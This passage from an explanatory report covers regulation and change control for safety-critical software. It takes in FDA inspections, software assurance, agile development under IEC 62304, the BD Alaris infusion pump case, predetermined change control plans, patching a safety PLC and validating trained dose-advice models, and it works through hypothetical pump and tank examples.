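| Before use | As a rule, no inspection of a 510(k) device; reviewers read the submission | Audits the quality system and examines technical documentation | Must finish an assessment before petrol enters the tank |
| Afterwards | On a schedule based on risk, or after a complaint or recall | At least once a year, and without notice at least once in five years | After some operating experience, and after changes |
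| Main question | Does the company have adequate procedures, and does it follow them? | The same, and does the pump meet the EU's requirements? | Will the trip achieve the safety it is there for? |

A US hospital may therefore be using the pump before any investigator has seen how the company works. Investigators can read design records only once the device is on the market or the company has taken a step such as submitting a 510(k). The FDA's inspection priorities include newly cleared devices and devices with many recalls or injury reports, so the pump's manufacturer can expect an inspection fairly soon.

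The manual groups the requirements into six areas, including design, change control and purchasing. At a company that neither the FDA nor a recognised auditor has visited before, the investigator works through a fixed list of topics, including design inputs, reviews, software validation and corrective action. If the last inspection went reasonably well, the investigator chooses at least one topic from each area, based on what could hurt patients. The FDA does not routinely inspect companies in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit serves regulators in several countries, but it may still inspect them when something goes wrong.

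Investigators may not use their list of observations to criticise the design. They can object that nobody reviewed PUMP-113, but not that 5 mg an hour is too high. A functional safety assessor, however, can and should object if a trip point of 7.0 m is too high. IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. It also recommends assessments at several stages, starting after the hazard analysis, when a wrong trip point is still easy to change.

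Until February 2026, companies could withhold internal audit reports, supplier audits and management review minutes from FDA investigators. The new US regulation ended that exemption. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Keisha Thomas of the FDA told a conference in May that investigators need a reason to ask for these files, such as a failure in risk management. However, the manual puts internal audits and management review on the fixed list for first inspections, so a new pump maker should be ready to discuss both.

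A lawyer from Johnson & Johnson said at the conference that the company was training staff to word internal audits more carefully. This could make the reports more accurate, but it could also make them vaguer, and an audit is useful only if it states its findings plainly, for example that nobody reviewed PUMP-113 before coding began. By the time of the conference, the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rules, too few to show an effect. Inspectors' observations most often concerned risk management, followed by outsourcing.

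### Software that runs the factory and keeps the records

ISO 13485 also requires a manufacturer to validate the software it uses for production and for the quality system, in proportion to the risk. The FDA's current guidance on such software, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), dates from 3 February 2026 and replaces a version from September 2025. Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA's CSA Guidance Is Final* (2026) describes the agency's new approach as a departure from validation in which companies test and document everything to the same depth. The guidance is not binding, and it does not cover the software inside the pump.

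A manufacturer following it first writes down what it uses each function for. It then asks whether a foreseeable failure could cause a quality problem that endangers someone, which the FDA calls a high process risk. The answer determines how the company tests the function and how much it records. All but the first of these examples come from the FDA:

| Function | If it fails | Suitable effort |
|---|---|---|
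| Measures the flow of each finished pump and accepts or rejects it without human review | Pumps that deliver too much drug reach hospitals | Detailed scripted tests |
| Asks staff whether a fault requires action on products already sold | The company misses a necessary recall | Detailed scripted tests, repeated in various scenarios |
| Opens a record when staff find a faulty part | The paperwork is late, but staff have already set the part aside | Check of the supplier; exploratory testing |
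| Shows a help menu | Users are confused | Check of the supplier and the installation |

Scripted testing follows written steps with an expected result for each. In exploratory testing, the tester has goals and pass criteria but chooses the steps while working. In one of the FDA's examples, a tester explores a spreadsheet that charts faulty products, types text into a number field and gets an error. The company adds a rule that permits only numbers, repeats the test and files a short record of the purpose, risk, tests, fault, conclusion, date and tester's name. The FDA encourages companies to keep the logs that software already produces instead of making screenshots.

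Suppose the system for faulty parts has 120 functions, 15 of which pose a high process risk. If a scripted test takes four hours including paperwork and an exploratory test takes one hour, using scripted tests for every function takes 480 hours. Using them only for the 15 high-risk functions and exploratory tests for the other 105 takes 165 hours. The 315 hours saved are better used on the flow-measuring station, because a wrong tolerance there would let every bad pump through, and no test of the pump's own software would reveal the error.

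The saving depends on classifying each function correctly, and the classification can change even if the function itself does not. The FDA describes a program that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. As long as a qualified person inspects the materials, a mix-up should not reach the product. If the company lets the software do that inspection too, the process risk becomes high. The FDA says its recommendations "correlate to higher-quality outcomes", but gives no figures to support this.

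Medicine makers have long used GAMP 5, a guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering that the FDA mentions as a further resource. Its second edition dates from 2022. It sorts software by how far a company has tailored it, from infrastructure such as operating systems through standard and configured products to custom programs. More tailoring generally means more testing, because fewer other customers have already found the faults. The category is a poor guide to how serious a failure would be, since a home-made spreadsheet for charts is a custom program and the flow-measuring station may run a standard product. Companies following GAMP 5 are therefore also expected to weigh the risk to patients.

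In the EU, makers of medicines and active substances follow the 2011 version of Annex 11, the part of the good manufacturing practice rules that covers computerised systems. Inspectors from the EU and an international inspection scheme recommended revising it to remove ambiguities, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025). The 2025 draft, as summarised in the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, requires risk management at every step, up-to-date system requirements and closer oversight of suppliers. It also tightens the rules on electronic signatures, security and audit trails, which are automatic logs of who changed what and when.

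The consultation ended on 7 October 2025, and EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) states that the drafting group is still working on the final text. A planned annex on AI from the same package is also still a draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Companies should therefore keep following the 2011 text.

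A chemical company that makes an active substance has to satisfy both Annex 11 and IEC 61511, sometimes for the same setting. If an engineer raises a reactor's temperature limit, a medicines inspector will ask whether the batch is still good and whether the log shows who made the change, and a functional safety assessor will ask whether the reactor can now overheat.

### Where short cycles and the rules collide

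Agile teams work in cycles of a few weeks, and after each one they show users a working product and revise their plans. Under continuous delivery, a server builds and tests every accepted change, so the software is always ready for release. DevOps extends this by bringing together the people who write software and those who run it. The *Agile Manifesto* of 2001 favours working software over comprehensive documentation, but a notified body still requires a design file.

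But IEC 62304 does not prescribe a sequence of phases. It requires certain results before certain steps, and Lie, Sánchez-Gordón and Colomo-Palacios (2020), in *DevOps in an ISO 13485 Regulated Environment*, list the clauses that cause friction:

| Clause | Requirement | How a team with short cycles can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5.3 | Each unit meets its acceptance criteria before integration | The server refuses code whose unit tests fail |
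| 5.8.5 | The team documents how and with which tools it built the release | Scripts define the build tools, and the team keeps them under version control |
| 5.8.6 | The team has completed all planned activities before release | Unfinished features stay on separate branches of the code |
| 5.8.8 | The team can repeat the release | The team archives the complete build environment |
| 8 | The team identifies every item and controls its versions | All tools use the same identifiers |

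The harder problem is the work that each release requires. Suppose a team finishes 40 features a year, the records for each take three hours, and every release needs 80 hours of manual tests and signatures. With one release a year, the total is 40 × 3 + 80 = 200 hours. With a release every two weeks, it is 120 + 26 × 80 = 2,200 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. If automated tests and generated reports reduce the work per release to eight hours, the total for 26 releases falls to 120 + 26 × 8 = 328 hours.

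TIR45, a report by the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), explains how to fit agile work into IEC 62304. AAMI published it in 2012 and revised it in 2023, and the FDA put it on its list of recognised standards. The report divides a project into releases, releases into increments, and increments into stories, which are small pieces of work that a user would notice. It assigns each activity in IEC 62304 to one or more of these levels.

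For the soft limit, the team would update the risk file, write PUMP-113, code it, review it and test the unit within the story. At the end of the two-week increment, it would test the soft limit together with the keypad and the hard limit, and repeat the older tests. Shortly before release, it would run all system tests on the final hardware, assess the remaining known faults and collect the signatures. The architecture and the overall plan are set at project level, though the team may revise them in any increment.

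Many teams therefore let developers share code freely and require formal approval only at release. Doctors and nurses can try each increment on a test bench, where no patient depends on it. Risk analysis, however, comes too late if a team leaves it until shortly before release, as in the projects that Kaestner describes.

The tank's engineers gain little from short cycles because their program has only a few dozen blocks and each new version would need another test with the real valve. On larger plant projects, automated tests against a simulated plant save time, as automated tests do for the pump.

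### Records from the version-control system

Stirbu and Mikkonen observe that developers tend to set compliance aside while they write a feature and return to it afterwards, often with help from specialists who do not know current development methods. Some also produce far more paperwork than the rules require, to be safe. In Stirbu and Mikkonen's GitHub prototype, a proposed code change includes its test results, and the reviewers' comments and approval become the record of the review. The design documents are text files stored next to the code, so each version of the software has a matching version of its design. Compliance staff use the same tool and can see a gap as early as the second week of the project. Stirbu and Mikkonen do not measure the time saved or report an auditor's verdict.

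US rules on electronic records require a signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or authorship. When someone clicks "approve", GitHub stores the account and the time, so the company has to add the rest for the click to count as a signature. Git, the program GitHub is built on, also lets users with sufficient rights rewrite the history of the code, and the company has to block this on the branch it releases from. Because the system now holds quality records, the company must validate these functions too, in proportion to their risk.

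The FDA can demand records before or instead of an inspection, so the team should be able to export the history of PUMP-113 in a form that people without a GitHub account can read.

### What reviews of the practice have found

Lie and colleagues searched research databases and the open web in March 2020 and collected 1,120 sources on DevOps in regulated development. They removed duplicates, irrelevant pages, advertisements and weak sources, followed up references, and ended with 26. These included research papers, company blogs and presentations.

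The 26 sources were mostly favourable, reporting faster feedback, lower costs and fewer defects, and named company culture as the biggest obstacle. The reviewers concluded that DevOps might suit medical devices particularly well, but the evidence for this is thin. None of the sources explicitly showed that a company with an approved quality system was using DevOps. The claims of improvement rest on three academic case studies, one of which covered four firms. The most striking figure, a 70% shorter release time, is an estimate by Cognizant, a software company, for a blockchain product it was proposing. The sources may also be skewed towards success, because people who abandon an approach rarely write blog posts about it.

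The review cites an earlier survey by Laukkarinen and colleagues, which concluded, less reassuringly, that agile methods may let more errors into the finished product but that teams recover from them faster. That trade-off suits a shopping website but not the pump, because a fast correction does not help a patient who has already received an overdose. Laukkarinen and colleagues suggested using continuous delivery inside the company and producing the documents for regulators from there, which fits with having a single gate at release.

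Another study in the review, by Wagenaar and colleagues, found 55 kinds of documents and other work products in 19 agile teams. The teams created most of them for their own use and few because an outsider required them. A company can therefore save work by accepting a team's own task list or test report as the official record.

### Small firms and hospitals that build their own software

A firm of six people needs a quality system with the same basic parts as a firm of 6,000. ISO 13485 lets it leave out what does not apply, such as sterilisation for a software product, but it still has to hold management reviews and internal audits. Auditors may not audit their own work, so a very small firm usually has to hire an outside auditor. If the firm pays a contractor to design the device, it remains responsible for the design file and must have access to it.

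Ready-made templates reduce the work of keeping records. *The AMPEL Platform* (Steinbach, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) mentions two public collections, one from Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London and one from Tidepool, which publishes the source code and documentation of its insulin-dosing software, which the FDA cleared in 2023. But a firm that uses templates may adopt procedures it will not follow, and FDA investigators check whether a company follows its own procedures. A short procedure that describes what six people actually do is safer than a copied one that assumes a quality department.

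Hospitals in the EU have a lighter route for software they build and use themselves. Steinbach and colleagues summarise the main conditions in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation:

- The hospital makes and uses the device within the same legal entity.
- No comparable device is on the market.
- The hospital has an appropriate quality management system.

A hospital could not use this route for an ordinary infusion pump, because many are already on the market. The hospital might use the route for a program that recommends opioid doses to a group of patients for whom no product exists. Where a university and its hospital are separate legal entities, the programmers may first have to change employers.

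Software that a hospital develops for its own use does not need approval from a notified body. Many guides still tell hospitals that they need ISO 13485 certification. Steinbach and colleagues call this advice a mistake and believe it leads some hospitals to give up and others to pretend that their software is not a medical device. Their own hospital, Leipzig University Medical Center, added documents to its existing system under ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and put its first in-house decision-support program into service in early 2026.

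The Leipzig team also wanted to share its work, but publishing a finished program could count as placing it on the market, and the hospital would then have to stop using it. The team therefore published the AMPEL platform without the part that reads in patient data. No device supplies data in the platform's format, so the published code cannot process any until another hospital writes that part. A commissioned legal opinion supports the argument that, for this reason, the code is not a medical device. No court has tested the argument, and the team says the status of open-source releases is under debate.

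Each hospital that adopts the platform has to write its own data connection, analyse the market and complete its own documentation. It can start from Leipzig's quality documents, which the team translated into English, stripped of local details and stored in the same repository as the code. It may treat the shared code as SOUP, which requires less documentation but leaves little freedom to adapt the code. Alternatively, it may copy parts of the code into its own program and test and document them as its own. How much work this saves is unknown, because Leipzig is so far the only hospital to have completed the process. Dresden University Hospital now has a project to study what repeating it requires.

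## Changing the software after release

Hospitals may use a pump for ten years or more, and a chemical plant may keep a safety trip for decades. During that time, engineers correct errors, close security gaps, replace parts that suppliers no longer support and add features. Each change can break existing functions.

### Why changes cause failures

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 (7.7%) of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software failures. In 192 of those cases (79%), the defect came from a change that the manufacturer made after the first version was on the market.

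A change can cause faults far from the lines the programmer edits. If the pump's first version had limited the rate to 500 ml an hour, its 16-bit dose check would have worked for the usual morphine bag, because the result would never have exceeded 50,000. An update raising the limit to 999 ml an hour would then have broken the check without changing its code.

Changes made after release caused 79% of the software recalls the FDA studied, but each change may still have been less risky than the first release. Suppose the first release has a 5% chance of causing a recall and each of 20 later updates has a 1% chance. On average, the first release then causes 0.05 recalls and the updates cause 0.20, or 80% of the total. The FDA did not report how many changes manufacturers made during the years it studied, so nobody can calculate the risk per change.

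The data are also old. Most of the recalls predate the FDA's 1997 design rules, and all of them predate IEC 62304. In newer data, software failures account for 11.3% of device recalls from 1999 to 2005, but the data do not separate defects in the first release from those introduced later. For plants, HSE attributed 20% of the 34 incidents it studied to changes made after commissioning.

### From a problem report to a new version

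Suppose a nurse tries to enter 6.60 ml an hour of morphine, but the decimal key does not register and the pump accepts 660. Because of the 16-bit error, the software calculates a dose of 4.64 mg an hour instead of 660 mg, so the dose does not trigger even the soft limit warning. The nurse sees the bag emptying, stops the pump and reports the event.

At the tank, the company that runs the pipeline wants to deliver twice as fast. The level will then rise by 0.10 m a minute instead of 0.05. The trip still closes the valve in time, at 7.3 m, but the bypass no longer has a safe time limit. If a technician switches it on at 7.0 m and forgets it, the level after 20 minutes plus three minutes of valve closing is:

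7.0 m + 23 minutes × 0.10 m a minute = 9.3 m

Cutting the bypass to eight minutes lowers the calculated level to 8.1 m, below the 8.5 m at which the tank overflows. The operator's alarm, which allows 13 minutes for a response, has to move from 6.35 m to 5.7 m.

| Step | Pump: wrong dose calculation | Tank: faster deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The hospital's complaint becomes a problem report with the software version and the rate entered | The operator files a change request before the first fast delivery |
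| Impact analysis | Programmers find the 16-bit multiplication and search for the same pattern elsewhere | Engineers recalculate every time limit that depends on the filling rate |
| Classification | Error in class C software; could cause death | Change to an assumption in the safety requirements specification |
| Approval | A named person approves the correction before coding starts | A named manager authorises the new settings |
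| Implementation | Multiplication with 32-bit numbers | New bypass timer in the PLC, new alarm setting in the control system |
| Regression tests | 655.3, 655.4, 660 and 999 ml an hour; all tests linked to the dose limits; timing of the motor control | The whole cause-and-effect table, including the bypass, with the real valve |
| Release | New version number, list of remaining faults, archived build | Review before start-up; archived copy of the program |
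| Notice to users | Hospitals learn which rates to avoid until they have the update | Operators and technicians receive training before the first fast delivery |

For medical device software such as a pump's, IEC 62304 defines a maintenance process. The manufacturer has to plan maintenance before release, judge how each reported problem affects safety, and analyse how a proposed change would affect the device and the systems connected to it. Programmers then make the change under the same rules as the original development, so even a one-line correction in class C software needs an updated design, unit tests and a documented release. The manufacturer must also tell users and regulators about problems in released software and the consequences of continuing to use it unchanged.

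For plants, OSHA's process safety rule requires a written management-of-change procedure. Before making a change, the company must document the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who authorised it. IEC 61511 also requires engineers to return to the earliest stage of the work that the change affects. In the tank example, that stage is the safety requirements specification, which records the assumed filling rate. A tank owner exempt from OSHA's rule may still have to do this under IEC 61511.

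A procedure that covered only program changes would have missed the problem at the tank, because nobody had proposed to change the program. Someone had to check the specification when the pipeline company called.

OSHA's rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that satisfies the original design specification. Technicians can easily misjudge whether equipment that contains software qualifies. A new level transmitter of the same model may have newer firmware that signals a fault with a low current where the old one used a high current, and the trip could then misinterpret the fault signal as an empty tank.

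### When a change needs a new FDA submission

A US manufacturer must obtain a new 510(k) clearance before selling a changed device if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. Manufacturers and FDA often disagreed about the word "significantly", so FDA's non-binding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks the decision into questions.

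The table applies the questions to the corrected multiplication and to one of the FDA's examples. In that example, a manufacturer replaces a pump's single alarm for a blocked line with two, so that the nurse knows whether the blockage is above or below the pump.

| Question | Corrected multiplication | Two blockage alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | No | No |
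| Does it only restore the specification of the last cleared device? | Yes: no submission, but a documented analysis | No |
| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not control effectively? | | No, the cleared pump already had an alarm for blockages |
| Does it add or alter a risk control that prevents significant harm? | | Yes: new 510(k) |
| Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance? | | |

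The correction that prevents fatal overdoses needs no submission because it restores a dose limit that the FDA has already reviewed. The more helpful alarm needs one because nobody outside the company has looked at the two alarms. The agency counts improvements as well as deteriorations because an intended improvement can have effects that its designers did not foresee.

The answer also depends on how good the original specification was. The FDA describes a laboratory analyser that merges new records with old ones. If a programmer made a coding error, the correction returns the software to its specification and the manufacturer only has to document it. If the programmer followed a badly worded requirement, the manufacturer has to continue with the remaining questions, as would a pump maker who had written the hard limit as 10 ml an hour instead of 10 mg.

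If the risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must submit it for FDA clearance even if it has passed every test. Unexpected test results require the manufacturer to reconsider a decision not to submit. Some changes can need clearance even though they leave the specification alone, and the FDA says a complete rewrite of a pump's motor control software may be one of them.

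Manufacturers must compare each new version with the last device the FDA cleared, not the previous version. Suppose the cleared pump sounds its blockage alarm after 60 seconds, and six updates each add five seconds to reduce false alarms. Each update looks harmless, but the alarm now takes 90 seconds to sound. The FDA wants the manufacturer to assess the full 30-second increase.

### The BD Alaris infusion pump

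BD, a large US device maker, lost most of its sales of a leading infusion pump for more than three years after changes of this kind accumulated. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2024), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. The order settled a case about what BD had told investors, and BD neither admitted nor denied the findings.

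When BD acquired the Alaris pump in 2015, it also took on a court-approved agreement from 2007 that gave the FDA extra powers over the pump because of earlier safety problems. In 2016 BD's own regulatory experts concluded that the software changes made over the years together required new clearance. When the team began to prepare a submission, it found that it lacked the data and records to explain how the software had changed.

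Reconstructing them would have delayed new features, so in October 2017 BD asked for clearance of only certain new features. The FDA replied that it could not begin its review without information on the earlier changes and why BD had not submitted them. BD withdrew the application in June 2018 and continued to sell the pump.

The withdrawal also delayed safety corrections. When an unplugged pump's battery ran down, the low-battery alarm sometimes failed and the pump stopped without warning. BD had warned hospitals and prepared a correction, but that correction was part of the withdrawn submission. By August 2019 the company was tracking more than 200 software problems. In October it told the FDA that its experts had put 37 of them in the category of greatest potential harm.

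BD proposed to keep selling the pump while it corrected the software and prepared a submission, and to update the roughly two million pumps in hospitals over three and a half years, or about 2,300 every working day. FDA staff rejected the plan as too slow and said they could not clear the device "piecemeal". They also corrected BD for using the word "enhancements" for the alarm fixes, which the FDA considered recall issues.

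BD stopped shipping, resumed in December 2019 without the FDA's agreement, and stopped again in January 2020 when the agency found out. From February it sold pumps only to existing customers with a medical need. The FDA cleared an updated version in July 2023, which allowed BD to return to full sales (MedTech Spectrum, *BD Receives FDA 510(k) Clearance for Updated BD Alaris™ Infusion System*). In December 2024, BD (2024) said it was still updating its fleet and described the pump as safe and effective. The company paid a $175 million penalty (SEC, *Becton Dickinson to Pay $175 Million for Misleading Investors*, 2024).

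BD linked the low-battery problem and an error code that could delay or interrupt infusions to 24 possible serious injuries and no deaths in a period with about 2.7 billion infusions, or fewer than one possible injury per 100 million. The harm is hard to assess because nurses do not report every event, and they may blame a patient's decline on the illness when the pump had stopped.

Judging by the order, missing records seem to have done more than the clearance rule to keep a finished safety correction out of hospitals, because the FDA had asked for exactly what change control should already have produced. A pump maker that files an impact analysis and test results for every change can prepare such a submission in weeks, but BD told the FDA in 2019 that it would need more than a year.

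### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that knows in advance which changes it will want to make can describe them in a predetermined change control plan and ask the FDA to approve the plan together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without the new submissions they would normally need.

FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance covers devices with trained models, which manufacturers often want to retrain. FDA's draft guidance of August 2024 applies to all types of device, according to JD Supra, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists completing the draft among the agency's priorities.

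The table shows how the three parts of a plan might look for the infusion pump. The pump's software stores the volume that each approved tubing set delivers per turn of the motor, and the maker expects to add new sets.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, specific enough to test | Up to five new tubing sets with an inner diameter within 5% of the present set; no change to the motor control |
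| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass criteria fixed beforehand | A laboratory measures 30 samples of each set at 1, 100 and 999 ml an hour; the flow must be within 5% of the setting; the maker repeats the tests of the older set |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks | A nurse may select the wrong set on the screen |

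The 5% limit on the diameter keeps the last risk small. If a nurse fits the widest new set allowed but selects the current one on the pump, the pump delivers 1.05² = 1.1025 times the intended amount, about 10% too much. Without the limit, the FDA would be approving an error of unknown size.

The earlier version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains how a manufacturer uses an authorised plan. The manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change, then follows the protocol and documents the result in its quality system. If the new tubing set fails the flow test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The labelling should state that the device has such a plan and explain changes as the manufacturer introduces them, so that a hospital can find out why its pumps behave differently after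 an update.

The plan must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes. A plan to "improve the dose check" would be too vague to authorise. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device can become illegal to sell, and the FDA may refuse a plan from a company whose poor quality system could endanger patients. BD could not have used a plan to get around its missing records, because a plan covers only future changes.

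The system relies on manufacturers to be honest about why a test failed. A manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a faulty laboratory scale in a flow test. But a company that blames its equipment after every failure will eventually pass by luck, and the FDA does not intend to review changes made under a plan again. An inspector could still find the pattern in the test records.

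Other countries may adopt similar arrangements. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, has finalised a document on the subject. Each authority still has to write its own rules.

### An urgent patch for the trip's controller

Makers cannot wait for a planned update to fix security flaws, and nobody can describe the flaws in advance. For the pump, a patch that only closes a security gap normally needs no submission to the FDA, but the maker must still show by analysis and tests that nothing else has changed.

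The tank's case is harder. Suppose the maker of the safety PLC announces a flaw that lets anyone with network access to the controller replace its program without a password, and releases firmware to fix it. The same PLC also runs the trips for 11 other units, so loading the firmware would stop them all. The next planned shutdown is five months away.

| Option | Remaining danger | Cost |
|---|---|---|
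| Patch tonight | New firmware that nobody on site has tested | All 12 units stop; staff test in a hurry |
| Disconnect the PLC today, patch at the shutdown | Somebody connects an infected laptop to the PLC | Manual checks for five months |
| Wait for the shutdown without other measures | Anyone on the plant network can disable the trip | Nothing, unless an attack happens |

If an attacker disables only the trip, the tank overflows on average once in 100 years, 200 times as often as the company's limit of once in 20,000 years. An attacker who also controls the control system can overfill the tank at will, and none of the safeguards in the analysis is left. Such attacks would have to happen less than once in 20,000 years to stay within the limit, and no company can show this for a controller with a known, unpatched vulnerability.

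Patching tonight is also risky, because the new firmware might treat currents below 4 mA differently or reset a setting to its default, and the trip could then fail every time. The plant's engineers cannot see the firmware's source code, so they cannot tell which functions the patch affects and have to repeat the tests for all 12 trips. At four hours each, that is 48 hours of work.

The better course is usually to disconnect first and patch later:

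1. Engineers confirm that the PLC has the affected firmware version, unplug its network cable and turn the key switch to the position that blocks program changes. They also ask the maker whether the flaw gets around the switch.
2. They compare the program in the PLC with the archived copy. A patch closes the gap but does not remove changes that an intruder has already made.
3. They check what the disconnection has broken. If the control system received the trip's level reading over the network, the alarm for a difference of more than 0.2 m no longer works. During deliveries, an operator therefore compares the two readings by hand every ten minutes, in which time the level rises by 0.5 m at the original filling rate.
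4. They load the new firmware on a spare PLC, run the cause-and-effect table with simulated signals, and check that the safety certificate covers the new version.
5. At the shutdown, they close a hand valve in the inlet pipe, load the firmware and the archived program, and test each trip with its real sensor and valve before the unit restarts.

Disconnecting the cable is itself a change, so management of change requires an end date and a signature for it. Without them, the cable may still be unplugged two years later, with nobody comparing the readings any more.

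If the program in the PLC differs from the archived copy, the engineers should stop the units at once, because they no longer know what the trips will do. They should also stop the units at once if the PLC cannot work without its network, for instance because it controls its valves over PROFIsafe and they cannot separate that network from the rest of the plant. The choice is easier in a plant with one controller for each unit, because the engineers can patch a tank's controller between two deliveries.

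## Using trained models inside the product

A trained model gets its behaviour from examples. A training program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs match the examples closely enough. The code that applies the parameters can be short and correct while the model gives wrong answers for some patients. An engineer then has no single line of code to change, as there was when correcting the pump's multiplication or shortening the tank's bypass timer.

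Suppose the pump maker adds a dose adviser, a model that suggests a morphine rate from a patient's age, weight, kidney function and earlier use of opioids. It learned from the records of 20,000 patients. Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024), in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, explain why such a component strains the usual controls on design. Its risks do not show in the code, and its performance depends on the training data. A model that keeps learning in use also breaks the rule that a manufacturer validates each change before release. They recommend keeping the existing controls and adding new ones for the data and the model:

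| Earlier method | Why it fails for the dose adviser | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a requirement to code | No part of the model corresponds to "suggest less for patients with weak kidneys" | A specification of the data |
| Code coverage | A single suggestion usually runs almost every line | Test data that the developers have never used |
| Tests at boundary values | The model's behaviour can change at points that nobody chose | Separate results for each group of patients |
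| Releasing a fixed, verified version | Patients and treatments change, and retraining can alter every suggestion | Monitoring in use and a full retest of each new version |
| Finding and correcting the faulty line | Nobody can pick out the faulty parameter | A conventional safety function that limits the output |

### Specifying the data and holding some back

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that contain trained models. The FDA treats the model as part of the way the device works, so it wants to know where the data came from and how the manufacturer cleaned and labelled them. For the dose adviser, the specification could read:

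| Item | Data for the dose adviser |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults after surgery; at least 10% with reduced kidney function |
| Sources | Training: six hospitals. Testing: three other US hospitals in different regions |
| Inputs | Measured weight in kg; a kidney test no more than 24 hours old |
| Correct answer | The range of rates that three anaesthetists, working separately, consider safe, with a rule for disagreements |
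| Processing | Test records go through only the steps that the pump itself will perform |

The FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and that three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. In one of its examples, every photograph of a melanoma includes a ruler, so a model can learn to recognise rulers instead of melanomas. Test photographs from the same clinic would not expose the mistake, because they contain rulers too. The dose adviser might learn that patients on ward 7 need little morphine, which would not help at a hospital where ward 7 treats broken legs.

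The specification must also define each input. The FDA points out that a manufacturer and a hospital may both have a field named "sex", but one may record sex at birth and the other what patients report.

Developers must not use the test data to choose between versions. Suppose they test ten versions on the same 200 patients, and each version makes an unsafe suggestion for 5% of patients overall. Each should make about ten errors, but if the errors are unrelated, the version with the fewest will typically make only five or six. A team that picks that version and reports its test result will understate the true error rate by about half.

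An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the adviser makes 20 unsafe suggestions for 1,000 test patients:

| Patients | Number | Unsafe suggestions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidney function | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Reduced kidney function | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The kidneys remove a by-product of morphine that also slows breathing, so patients with poor kidney function, who get the worst dose suggestions, are also harmed most by an overdose. The FDA recommends reporting results separately by patient characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, and by hospital and equipment, with confidence intervals.

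Small groups give weak evidence even when the test finds no unsafe suggestions. If the test includes 40 patients over 90 and the adviser makes no unsafe suggestion for them, the true rate could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/40)). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 such patients with no unsafe suggestions. A manufacturer that cannot find that many should state the gap in the labelling, where the FDA wants known limitations disclosed to users.

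The draft guidance was still not final in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made completing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027. Even the final version will not be binding.

### Limiting the output and monitoring the model

The hard limit in PUMP-112 applies to the adviser's suggestions as well as to the nurse's entries, but it would still accept 8 mg an hour when the correct rate is 0.8. The manufacturer could add a narrower rule that the adviser may only suggest rates within 20% of the doctor's prescription. For a prescription of 2.0 mg an hour, that allows 1.6 to 2.4. The rule takes a few lines of ordinary code, which the team can trace and test as usual. However, a patient who needs twice the prescribed rate would have to wait for a doctor.

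A rule that keeps a trained model's output within safe limits works only if those limits are known. A program that labels photographs of moles "harmless" or "suspicious" has no such limits, and no simple check can detect a wrong label. The remaining protection is a doctor, who may look less closely after the program has been right many times.

A model can also get worse without any change to the software. If hospitals start giving surgical patients a second painkiller, the patients need less morphine, but the adviser goes on suggesting the old rates. The manufacturer therefore has to keep checking the suggestions. Suppose specialists review 500 a month and expect ten, or 2%, to be unsafe. If the manufacturer investigates whenever they find 17 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in three years. If the true rate doubles to 4%, each monthly review will have about a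 three-in-four chance of triggering one.

Retraining may then correct the problem, and a predetermined change control plan can authorise it in advance. Retraining may change every parameter, so engineers cannot retest only the affected functions, as they can with ordinary code. Among the same 1,000 patients, a new version might cut unsafe suggestions from 20 to 15 overall but raise them from 11 to 13 for patients with reduced kidney function, the most vulnerable group. The acceptance criteria therefore need a limit for each group.

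### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Three studies have examined US recalls of devices that contain trained models. They cover overlapping sets of devices, so they do not independently confirm each other.

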